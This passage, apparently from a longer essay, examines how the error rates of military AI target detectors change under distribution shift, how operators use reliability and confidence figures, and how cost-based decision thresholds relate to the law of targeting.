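Low accuracy alone isn't evidence of a shift in the data, though. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, another review of the book, reports that Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. Without an error rate from before the deployment, that figure can't show whether a change in conditions caused the errors.

When a detector performs worse on new data, most tests can't separate the causes. *SULAND v2* (2026), which moved landmine detectors between Italian and American imagery, found that performance changed but could not measure how much each difference between the two sets of imagery contributed. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) reports the same problem for overhead imagery in general. A unit may therefore know that its detector lost 20 points between two countries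 but be unable to tell how many it would lose in a third.

### Why unlabelled pictures can't reveal the accuracy

A unit in a new area soon has thousands of new pictures but hardly any ground truth. Suppose the detector flags 1,950 of the first 10,000 vehicles there, compared with 1,350 in the old area, and nobody has checked any of them. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Share of launchers | Alerts that are right |
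|---|---|---|
| Label shift: there are more launchers, and the detector works as before | 17% | 79% |
| Covariate shift: more vehicles have the look that triggers an alert, and that look means what it did before | 14% | 67% |
| The share of launchers is the same, but the detector works worse | 10% | 31% |

More pictures would give a more precise estimate of the share of alerts, but would not show which explanation is true. An officer can see snow on the ground but cannot tell how many of the flagged shapes under it are launchers.

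Two battlefields could produce exactly the same pictures even though the flagged vehicles are launchers on one and perfect decoys on the other. Any method that uses only the pictures must give the same estimate for both battlefields, so it is wrong about at least one.

In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that labelled old data and unlimited unlabelled new data determine a classifier's accuracy on the new data only if some assumption about the change also determines how probable each label is for each new input. Those probabilities are enough to build the best possible classifier, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as building that classifier. They also showed that a method that gives the right error rate under covariate shift gives the wrong one under label shift, and vice versa.

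Accuracy estimates made without labels can still be useful when the assumption holds. Garg and colleagues' method picks a cutoff score so that the share of old cases scoring above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. If the classifier was right on 80 percent of the old cases, and 80 percent of its scores on them were above 0.6, the cutoff is 0.6. If 65 percent of its scores on new pictures are above 0.6, the estimated accuracy on those pictures is 65 percent. In their tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

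The method assumes that scores fall as accuracy falls. In Simpson's test, the stated confidence was 90 percent while accuracy was 25 percent, so a method of this kind could have greatly overestimated accuracy.

### Drift detectors

A drift detector is software that monitors incoming data and raises an alarm when they differ from the old data. Simple detectors compare properties such as the brightness of the pictures or the share of vehicles that get each label. They can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a new camera that the classifier handles well, and miss a small change that makes the classifier far less accurate.

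Newer ones try to react only to harmful changes. The method of Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier that can also produce many slightly different versions of its answers.
2. Take batches of old cases and record, for each batch, the highest rate at which any version disagrees with the main answers.
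3. Do the same with a batch of new cases, and raise an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in 90 percent of the old batches.

If nothing has changed, this gives a false alarm for about 10 percent of batches. The researchers then tried it on data where they knew that accuracy had fallen. The numbers are the share of harmful changes it caught:

| Data | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
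|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients at different hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of small photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from different hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

This check needs no labelled cases from the new setting, and a drone can photograph 50 vehicles in minutes. But with 50 photographs it missed about a quarter of the harmful changes, and the results varied a lot between runs. Some alternatives were much worse. One that compares the mix of the classifier's outputs caught only 12 percent of the harmful changes with 50 photographs, hardly more than the permitted rate of false alarms. A unit that ran a check every day at the 10 percent level would also get about three false alarms a month.

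The method assumes that the versions disagree more when the main classifier is wrong. If they all make the same mistake, it raises no alarm. A detector that uses only pictures also can't detect that building firms now own the eight-wheeled lorries, because the pictures haven't changed.

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) proposes a monitor that estimates from a single unlabelled picture how the detector trades off missed objects against false alarms in the current conditions. Engineers first have to measure how the detector behaves under conditions such as blur, noise or fog, so the estimates are most credible when the current conditions resemble the measured ones.

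A drift alarm doesn't reveal the new error rate either. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) criticises recent drift detectors for giving no guidance on what an organisation should do after an alarm. The sensible response for a military unit is to stop using the old error rates and check some outputs.

### Reweighting old results

If a test recorded its conditions, a unit can recombine the results to match the present mix:

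new rate = sum over conditions of (present share of the condition × rate measured in that condition)

In the invented test of 100 launchers, the average sensitivity was 85 percent. Suppose that in a winter campaign 30 percent of the launchers appear on clear days with a steep camera angle, 10 percent on clear days with a shallow angle, 20 percent at night and 40 percent in snow. With the rates from the test, the reweighted sensitivity is

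0.30 × 97 + 0.10 × 80 + 0.20 × 67 + 0.40 × 38 ≈ 65 percent

Reweighting needs no new labelled cases, but two-fifths of the estimate now depends on the eight launchers filmed in snow. By a standard formula, the 100 launchers with these weights are equivalent to only about 39 equally weighted ones. Reweighting can't help with a condition that the test left out, because there are no results to weight.

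The calculation assumes that the detector does as well in this winter's snow as it did in the snow of the test. Label shift permits a similar shortcut. If the old rates still hold, a unit can work out the new base rate from the share of vehicles flagged:

base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

For 1,950 alerts among 10,000 vehicles, this gives an estimated base rate of (0.195 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 17 percent. If snow has degraded the detector and the true base rate is still 10 percent, the unit would believe that 79 percent of its alerts were right when only 31 percent were.

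### Prediction sets after a shift

Prediction sets have the same weakness. The sets described earlier have 98 percent coverage by day and 58 percent at night, which averages 90 percent only if a fifth of the cases are at night. If the unit starts flying mostly after dark, and three-fifths of the cases are at night, average coverage drops to 74 percent.

Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, propose a method for when the mix of groups in the data changes. They train a second classifier to estimate which group a new case belongs to, and give old cases from that group more weight in setting the cutoff. The method needs no labels from the new setting, but it does need enough labelled old cases from each group. The guarantee also requires that the second classifier is accurate, at least on average within each new setting, and that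 every new case belongs to a group in the old data. For example, if a unit has only day and night cases, the guarantee does not cover its first operation in snow.

Other methods rely on other assumptions. *Split Conformal Prediction with Label-Shift-Adjusted Bayesian Scores* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) corrects for a changed mix of outcomes. In its tests on molecules, coverage still fell under stronger shifts, because the correction depended on the model's predictions for the new cases. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) allows the inputs for each label to change by a limited amount. Its method lost less coverage but produced larger sets. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives upper limits on how much coverage a shift can remove and uses unlabelled data to choose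 weights that reduce the loss. None of these methods can confirm from the pictures alone that its assumption holds on a particular battlefield.

In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) built prediction sets for software that recognises human actions. The sets were designed to contain the right action 90 percent of the time. When the camera's viewpoint changed, they still did so 92 percent of the time. On a different data set, recorded with another sensor, the figure fell to 50 percent, and at least one action was almost never included when it was the right answer. The old cutoffs gave no indication beforehand of which change would be harmless.

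They also proved that no amount of unlabelled data can correct the cutoffs if the data may change in any way. Without newly labelled data, a method could stay safe by listing more possible labels, but on some battlefields the extra ones would be unnecessary. Label shift is again the easy case. If each label has its own cutoff, the cutoff for launchers depends only on the scores launchers get, so it stays valid however many launchers there are.

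### Checking a fresh sample

Checking new outputs against ground truth requires the weakest assumptions. The checked cases must be a random sample of cases from the new conditions, and those conditions must last long enough for the results to be useful. The number of cases needed depends on what the unit wants to know.

A small sample is enough to detect a large drop in the share of alerts that are right. Suppose that share used to be 67 percent, and the unit checks 20 random new alerts and treats 12 or more wrong ones as a sign of a drop. If nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm only about 1 percent of the time. If the share has fallen to 31 percent, the rule catches the drop 87 percent of the time. Measuring the new share to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 independent alerts. Estimating the new sensitivity with similar precision takes about 100 launchers, including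 ones the detector missed. If 10 percent of vehicles are launchers, the unit would have to check about 1,000 random vehicles to find that many.

A unit that checks outputs continuously can't just reapply the 20-alert rule every day, because each check adds to the chance of a false alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a running test that compares a model's average loss with its level under normal conditions. The test limits the chance of a false alarm and is designed to detect real deterioration as soon as possible.

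Prediction sets need more checked cases, particularly if every label must have its own guarantee. To set the cutoff for launchers, the unit could check m launchers and use the worst result among them. The cutoff is too strict only if all m happen to be among the 90 percent that the classifier handles best, which has a probability of 0.9^m. Han and colleagues limit the total risk of such a failure to 5 percent by allowing each label only a small part of it:

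m ≥ ln(0.05 / (2K)) / ln(0.9), where K is the number of labels

With three labels, such as launcher, tanker and crane, this comes to at least 46 cases of each, and with the 60 actions in their experiment, at least 74. With 79 cases per action, the sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary cutoffs based on the same cases, and with 149 they were still more than twice as large. Rare labels take the most checking. If one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, a unit that checks vehicles at random will have to look at about 4,600 to find 46.

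Retraining a detector takes far more data than measuring its performance. *Point, click, destroy* estimates that training a single algorithm takes perhaps 10,000 accurately labelled images. A unit that can't collect that many could still check 100 alerts, if it can find out what the vehicles were, to learn whether the existing detector is worth using.

### An opponent who adapts

Unlike snow, an enemy responds to the detector. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that adversaries may act in deceptive ways that "quickly render training data obsolete". Past error rates then describe how the system performed against an opponent who has since changed.

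Decoys mainly raise the false positive rate. On a road with 100 launchers and 900 other vehicles, the original detector raises 135 alerts, and 90 of them are right. If the enemy adds 100 decoys and the detector flags 80 of them, it raises 215 alerts, but still only 90 are right. The chance that an alert is right drops from 67 to 42 percent.

Concealment mainly lowers the sensitivity, and a unit can't detect this from the alerts alone. The detector raises 90 alerts, 45 of them correct, whether the enemy hides launchers well enough to halve the sensitivity to 45 percent or half the launchers leave. A unit that checks only the alerts would get the same results in both cases, although the detector misses 55 launchers in the first and only 5 in the second.

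The rates can get worse even if no enemy commander deliberately changes anything. Suppose 80 of the 100 launchers stand in the open, where the detector finds 97.5 percent of them, and 20 stand under trees, where it finds 60 percent. Overall, it finds 90. If the army destroys those 90, about 2 of the remaining 10 are in the open and 8 are under trees. Even if the detector does as well as before in each place, its sensitivity for the remaining launchers is about 68 percent, because most of those that were easy to find have been destroyed.

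These changes make old checks less useful. A unit that checks 10 random alerts a week has 520 checks after a year, enough to estimate the share of alerts that were correct over that year to within about 4 percentage points. But many of those checks may involve tactics the enemy has since abandoned. The last four weeks provide only 40 checks and a margin of about 15 points, but they may still be the better guide after a change in tactics. Reporting both figures would let a commander see whether recent results differ from the full-year figure.

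### Stating where a rate applies

A figure such as "90 percent sensitivity" is incomplete without the date of the test and the conditions in which the testers measured it. The display can then compare those conditions with the present case:

| | Test | Present alert |
|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | December 2026 |
| Software version | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Ground | Dry | Snow |
| Time of day | Day | Day |
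| Camera angle below the horizon | 50–70 degrees | 25 degrees |
| Enemy decoys | None seen | Reported since October |

Nobody has measured the detector's error rate in snow, at this angle or against these decoys. A confidence score of 0.91 is no substitute for that measurement, because it comes from the same detector.

Some of these comparisons are easy to automate. Shaya points out that software can usually get the angle of a picture from the radar system, compare it with the angle of the nearest training picture of each candidate vehicle, and pass the case to an analyst if the gap is large. *ATRNet-STAR* records the angle, radar band, scene and resolution of every picture, and reports that most of the collection flights took place at night, in light wind and without rain or snow. Even a data set designed for variety therefore has limits, and users can identify them only because its makers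 recorded the collection conditions.

Automatic warnings can be too frequent to be useful. If a system checks ten independent conditions, and each is within the tested range 95 percent of the time, about 40 percent of the alerts will be outside the range on at least one. Testers should therefore find out which conditions affect the error rates and set warnings only for those. Combinations of conditions also matter, because a test may have covered snow and shallow angles but never the two together.

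A list also cannot include every relevant condition. The launcher test might have recorded the weather and the angle but not the colour of the paint. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the US Air Force's programmes for command and control, favours narrow uses of AI partly for this reason. In such uses, people "can still have a fairly good intuition" about what the results should look like, he said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. An officer who knows the road may notice that something is wrong while every recorded condition is still within its range.

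## How people use error rates and confidence figures

Giving people an aid's error rate or confidence score improved their decisions in some experiments and made no difference in others. The effect depends largely on which figure they see and whether it gives them a reason to act differently.

People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow the advice more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead an officer to act on a wrong alert, or to overlook a launcher because no alert appeared. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as an example of aversion. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly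 identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### Telling users how reliable an aid is

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, showed 91 college students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base, and asked whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, while others had an aid that was right about 90, 75 or 60 percent of the time. At every level of reliability, misuse (relying on the aid when it was wrong) was more common than disuse (rejecting it when it was right), with average rates of 27 percent for misuse and 13 percent for disuse.

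Misuse doesn't necessarily cause more errors than disuse, though. An aid that is right 90 percent of the time gives nine times as much right advice as wrong. If the two rates are shares of the wrong and the right advice respectively, such an aid would lead to about 3 errors of misuse and 12 of disuse per 100 slides.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people use an aid better when they are told how reliable it is. Their simulated aid resembled a rifle-mounted device that sends a laser signal to a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet. A reply reliably identifies a friend, but no reply, the "unknown" result, could mean an enemy, a neutral person or a friend without a working transponder. The researchers told half the participants how reliable the "unknown" result was. They compared each participant's readiness to shoot with the best level, given the share of enemies and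 the payoffs for right and wrong decisions.

*Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of Canadian military research, reports that participants had difficulty estimating a combat identification aid's reliability from experience. They trusted aids they believed were accurate, but these beliefs were often wrong. Telling them the aid's true reliability led them to trust and rely on it more appropriately.

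Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then compared four ways to display the aid's reliability. They showed it as either a pie chart or a mesh that visibly degraded as reliability fell, and placed the display either with the identification or apart from it. Participants relied on the aid more appropriately when the two were together, and told friends from enemies better with the mesh. This favours putting the reliability of an alert in the box around the vehicle, where the officer is already looking, instead of in a separate panel.

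A study with real rifles suggests that reliability matters outside a simulator too. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 American military police soldiers fired at targets while wearing goggles that dimmed their vision to different degrees. An identification aid on their rifles was right either 100 or 60 percent of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability affected how many friendly targets the soldiers shot at, but neither had a clear effect on how many threats they missed. With only 12 soldiers, the study could easily have failed to detect a modest effect.

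### Which figure to show

Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, compared three descriptions of the same detector. At the University of Michigan, 60 students controlled a simulated swarm of drones while looking for people in the drones' photographs. They could see only one task at a time, so looking at the photographs reduced their control of the swarm. A detector raised an alert when it found someone, and a person was present in 30 percent of the trials. Each student completed 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a better one.

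One group saw the detector's overall accuracy. A second saw its predictive values, the shares of alerts and of silences that were right. The third saw its sensitivity and the share of empty cases in which it correctly stayed silent. These are the results for the weaker detector:

| Figures shown | Silences accepted without a check | Average score (out of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| 74% of all results right | 47% | 10.58 |
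| 54% of alerts right, 92% of silences right | 84% | 10.97 |
| 87% of threats flagged, 69% of empty cases not flagged | 38% | 9.93 |

With the better detector, the scores were 12.15, 12.22 and 11.38. Across both detectors, the third group did significantly worse than the other two, which did about equally well. The third group needed Bayes' rule to use its figures properly, but the researchers hadn't given it the base rate that the rule requires. Du and colleagues suggest testing whether the base rate would have helped, and whether people do better with counts, such as "13 of 24 alerts were right", than with percentages.

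The higher scores came from better control of the drones, as the groups found threats about equally accurately. The predictive values therefore mainly saved people unnecessary checks and didn't help them catch more of the detector's mistakes. Saving those checks is still valuable to an officer with several screens to watch.

Du and colleagues also treat 92 percent as the ideal share of silences to accept, because 92 percent of them were right. This standard is doubtful because someone who can't tell which silences are wrong has the same reason to check each one. The best policy is therefore to check all or none, depending on how much effort a check takes. This makes the scores better evidence than the checking rates.

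For the launcher detector, the experiment supports showing users a figure such as "67 percent of alerts like this one were right" rather than the detector's sensitivity. But someone has to update that figure whenever the base rate changes.

### Confidence that changes from case to case

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) describes an experiment with 30 instructor pilots and an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on their aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 saw continually updated information about its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. The group with updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely, and was more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working.

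A later experiment found no such benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. About half the students also saw whether the software was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they knew meant 90 or 60 percent. Overall, they used the advice no more accurately than the other students. They were more likely to reject advice with the lower rating, which helped them avoid wrong advice but also made them reject more of the right advice.

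The difference in accuracy at low confidence probably explains much of the contrast. The pilots' aid was right 89 percent of the time at high confidence and 25 percent at low confidence. If each level accounted for half the cases and there were only two options, a pilot who followed all the advice would be right 57 percent of the time, and one who did the opposite of the low-confidence advice would be right 82 percent of the time. In the vehicle experiment, the advice was right 75 percent of the time overall. Reversing the low-confidence half would have lowered this to 65 percent, so a lower rating was useful there only as a prompt to look for a mistake.

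Some pilots rejected all low-confidence advice, including the quarter of it that was right. A display could reduce this problem by pairing the score with an instruction, such as "check a second image", so that users don't have to invent their own rule.

Changing the format of a confidence figure may not be enough to improve how people use it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reviews work by Bartlett and McCarley, who asked people to judge, with help from an automated aid, whether pictures contained more blue or more orange dots. They showed the aid's certainty as a rating, a percentage and a likelihood ratio such as 39 to 1. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid, even though a likelihood ratio is in theory what someone needs to combine the aid's evidence with their own.

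A confidence display can also do harm if its scores are wrong. The overconfident program in the Air Force's missile test would have most misled the users who paid the closest attention to its scores.

### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, surveyed in May 2025, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, surveyed in 2022. To match the cadets, they selected members of the public who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

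Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or an adversary. After five practice rounds, they did ten test rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave a first answer, usually received advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and said it had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

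| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the adviser was described as well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was described as still being tested | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows cover only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The description of the testing affected how often cadets changed their answers, but whether the adviser was an AI (6.5 percent changed their answer) or a human (6.1 percent) made little difference. The paper's summary statistics show overall rates of changed answers about twice as high for both samples, so the contrast between the two descriptions of the testing is more informative than the exact percentages.

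Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, but the cadets' response to the descriptions is weak evidence for this. The label was only verbal, and the researchers varied it independently of whether the advice was correct, so a "well tested" adviser was wrong just as often as one still being tested. It makes sense to trust a tested system more outside the experiment, but following the label within it couldn't improve anyone's accuracy. The cadets' response therefore doesn't show that they were good at judging which advice was right.

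The advice was also right only about half the time, so it was no better than guessing between two possible answers. The best strategy was to ignore it and study the picture. Someone who did this would have shown no automation bias, but under the paper's measure, every refusal of correct advice would have counted as algorithm aversion.

The lower rate of following wrong advice is stronger evidence. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. The researchers estimate rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public when they count only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age, practice scores and attitudes to AI. West Point's training may explain this gap, but so may other differences, such as nationality, motivation or the three years between the surveys. The cadets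 also got 77 percent of their practice answers right, against 52 percent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. The calculation uses 516 cadet rounds, very close to the number expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 percent ≈ 519). The paper counts advice as followed only when someone changes their answer, so a cadet who kept an answer that the AI had confirmed would apparently have counted as rejecting the advice. If so, the 44 and 45 percent rejection rates greatly overstate algorithm aversion. The researchers acknowledge that some people may have kept their answers because they were confident in themselves, not because they distrusted the AI.

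### Explanations and citations

An explanation should help people catch a wrong output, but it can also make the output more persuasive. In the vehicle experiment, students saw either a little or a lot about how the software had reached its advice. The fuller display let them see, for example, that the software had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route. It made them more accurate and faster, but the improvement came from accepting more of the right advice. They rejected wrong advice no more often than with the sparser display, although the fuller one contained the clues they needed.

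*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem with written answers. Participants were most accurate with both an explanation and sources when a language model's answer was right, but with sources alone when it was wrong. Sources generally increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, though some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

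That reaction is risky because the sources may be irrelevant. In a randomised trial reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people asked a chatbot any question they liked and received an answer with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were real, and others were drawn at random from other people's questions. Citations increased trust even when they were random, and participants who checked them trusted the answers less.

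*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reached a similar conclusion after doctors answered questions about written cases with help from a model that cited its sources. According to the study, citations meant to encourage doctors to check an answer can become a substitute for checking it. However, every doctor saw citations, so the experiment can't show how much of the false reliance the citations caused.

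Together, these experiments suggest that it is better to give users sources they can check quickly than a fluent explanation. An intelligence summary could show the relevant sentence from each report, with the report's date, beside the claim. A list of 20 document numbers may make the summary look well supported even if nobody opens the documents.

### Rare errors in reliable systems

More accurate aids can make people worse at catching the aids' errors. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids that were always highly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low. Someone who has checked 200 correct outputs in a row has little reason to expect an error in the next one.

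Suppose one aid is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases and its users catch 70 percent of the mistakes, while a better aid is wrong in 1 of every 100 and its users catch 20 percent. After review, the first aid leaves 3 errors per 100 cases and the second leaves 0.8. The second aid is safer, but human review catches a much smaller share of its errors. A commander who assumed that reviewers would again catch 70 percent would expect 0.3 errors per 100 cases instead of 0.8.

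Showing more information on the screen may not solve this. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Gegoff et al., 2023) reports an experiment in which participants knew how reliable an automated aid was before each block of trials. Seeing more of the aid's reasoning helped them reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid but not from the more reliable one. The researchers suspected that people hadn't examined the fuller display closely enough when they expected the advice to be right.

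### Workload and time pressure

There is less evidence on time pressure. The harder rounds in the West Point study had a shorter deadline but also hid part of the aircraft, so the study can't isolate the effect of the deadline. The nearest military evidence concerns workload. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US Army aviators manage four tasks at once for about five minutes at a time. The aviators could hand any task to software that was 70 percent reliable in some trials and 90 percent in others.

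The aviators used the software about equally at both levels of reliability. Their stated trust didn't predict how much they used it either, so a survey that finds appropriate trust is poor evidence of appropriate use. They were more likely to accept a prompt to switch the software on when their workload was higher. Using it improved their performance but didn't reduce the workload they reported. The sample was small, and the short trials gave the aviators little time to learn how reliable the software was.

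Workload may also make a simple confidence signal more useful. Experiments that found benefits from graded alarms, such as "caution" and "warning", usually gave people a second task at the same time. People with time to inspect every case have less need to know which alerts to inspect first. Graded signals are therefore promising for an officer with hundreds of detections to sort through, provided the officer has time to inspect the ones they select.

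### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Many of these participants were students, who knew little about the task and faced no serious consequences. The pilots in the icing experiment resemble military staff more closely. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also cites studies of experts in more realistic settings, which generally found benefits from showing how automation works. The finding that this information helps may therefore apply to military staff more reliably than the measured size of the benefit.

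A bigger difference is that the students in the Michigan and vehicle experiments learned after every trial whether the software had been right, while a targeting officer may never find out. The students could therefore adjust their reliance within minutes. The laboratory aids also made mistakes much more often than a good operational system should, so these experiments may underestimate how hard it is to stay alert for rare mistakes.

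When people see the advice also matters. Kahn and colleagues made participants give their own answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them less willing to change it. In the Maven Smart System, the yellow box is already on the video when the officer looks. A headquarters could ask one analyst to assess a sample of images without the boxes and compare the results, but doing this for every detection would take too long.

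Staff also work under orders and deadlines. Kahn and colleagues warn that procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual operator has automation bias. Commanders reportedly bypassed database warnings before the Minab strike. A clearer warning might not have stopped them, but a rule that blocked the target until someone re-checked it could have.

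A headquarters can test a display on its own staff using old cases where the truth is known. Half the officers would see the usual boxes, and half would also see the share of similar alerts that were right. The testers would count both the wrong alerts officers accepted and the right ones they rejected, because a display that made officers reject everything would do well on the first count alone. They would need about 200 independent judgements of wrong alerts in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 10 percent in the share of wrong alerts accepted.

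## How much certainty a decision requires

An officer who knows that an alert has a 67 percent chance of being right still has to decide what to do. The right choice depends on what actions are available and how bad each possible mistake would be.

### The cost rule

Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing between acting and not acting. Let p be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher. Let W be the cost of a wrong action, here a strike on something that isn't a launcher, and M the cost of a wrong omission, here leaving a real launcher alone. If correct decisions cost nothing, the average costs are

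cost of striking = (1 − p) × W

cost of leaving the vehicle = p × M

Striking has the lower average cost when (1 − p) × W is less than p × M, which rearranges to

p > W / (W + M)

If a wrong strike is 19 times worse than a missed launcher, a strike requires a probability above 19/20, or 95 percent, that the vehicle is a launcher, which means odds better than 19 to 1. At a base rate of 10 percent, the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the evidence needs a combined likelihood ratio above 171. One alert from the example detector has a ratio of 18. Two fully independent alerts have a combined ratio of 324, which raises the probability to 97 percent.

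No test can measure the 19, because it is a judgement about the value of lives and military gains. But people can often agree on a decision without agreeing on this number. If one officer thinks a wrong strike is 5 times worse than a missed launcher and another thinks it is 50 times worse, the first would need to be 83 percent certain before striking and the second 98 percent. Both would refuse to strike at 67 percent, and they would disagree only when the certainty is between 83 and 98 percent.

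The rule works only if the probability is calibrated. With the overconfident detector described earlier, an officer who treated scores of about 0.95 as meeting the bar would be wrong in one strike in five.

Even when certainty is measured well, a 95 percent threshold allows many mistakes in a large campaign. If each of the 13,000 American strikes on Iran had only just met that threshold, about 650 would have hit the wrong target.

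A correct strike can also kill bystanders. If B measures that harm, the required probability becomes W / (W + M − B). When B is half of M, it rises from 95 to about 97 percent. When B is as large as M, even certainty that the vehicle is a launcher can't justify the strike.

### A second look or an attack

The officer often has a third choice, which is to look again. Suppose a second drone carries a different kind of sensor with the same error rates, and the two sensors err independently. On a scale where a missed launcher costs 1 and a wrong strike costs 19, sending the drone costs 0.02. These are the average costs for a vehicle with a 67 percent chance of being a launcher:

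| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Strike now | 6.33 |
| Leave the vehicle | 0.67 |
| Look again, and strike only after a second alert | 0.40 |

The 0.40 consists of 0.020 for the flight, 0.067 for launchers that the second sensor misses and 0.317 for strikes on other vehicles that the sensor wrongly flags. The first alert therefore justifies a second look but not an attack. If a second look were certain to settle the question, sending the drone would be worthwhile at any probability above 2 percent.

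Further checks can still help when the probability is already high enough to justify a strike. After a second alert, the probability is 97 percent and an immediate strike has an average loss of 0.51. Taking a third independent look, and striking only if it also produces an alert, would cut the average loss to 0.14.

Waiting can also do harm, because the launcher may drive away or fire. If it seems about to fire on a town, failing to strike it becomes much worse. A wrong strike might then be only 3 times as bad as not striking a real launcher, which would lower the required certainty to 75 percent.

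### The duty to verify and the rules on doubt

The law of armed conflict doesn't set a percentage for how certain an attacker must be about a target. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Article 50 requires them to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools.

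The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it accepts many of its targeting rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to reject the presumption of civilian status. Its 2023 revision says commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a series of posts from West Point's Lieber Institute. Another post in the series defends the older position, which held that a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows.

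A presumption determines what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, but not how much evidence is enough to overcome it. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, report that the protocol's drafters left this unsettled and rejected proposals to specify when the presumption of civilian status ends. Schmitt and Schauss argue that the articles can't prohibit every attack that involves some doubt, because states have always attacked under uncertainty. There is broad agreement that mere speculation is not enough to overcome the presumption.

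Several standards fall between these extremes. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial", and this doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops. American ground forces in Afghanistan and Iraq had to have "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes account of the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm that a mistake could cause to the attacking forces or to civilians. The ICRC's approach is the closest to the cost rule because it considers the harm from wrongly attacking and from wrongly holding fire.

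Schmitt and Schauss also describe a proposal by the law professor Geoffrey Corn, who borrows standards from American law on police searches:

| Target | Standard |
|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers and military equipment | Reasonable suspicion |
| Objects that normally have a civilian use | Probable cause |
| Civilians taking a direct part in hostilities | Preponderance of the evidence |
| Unconventional targets outside an area of active hostilities | Similar to clear and convincing proof |

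Lawyers usually take "preponderance" to mean more likely than not, or just over 50 percent. If the required certainty depends on how bad each kind of error would be, a 50 percent threshold makes sense only if mistakenly killing a civilian is no worse than failing to attack a fighter. Corn's standards are easier to defend as minimum amounts of information, which is closer to Keynes's idea of weight than to a probability.

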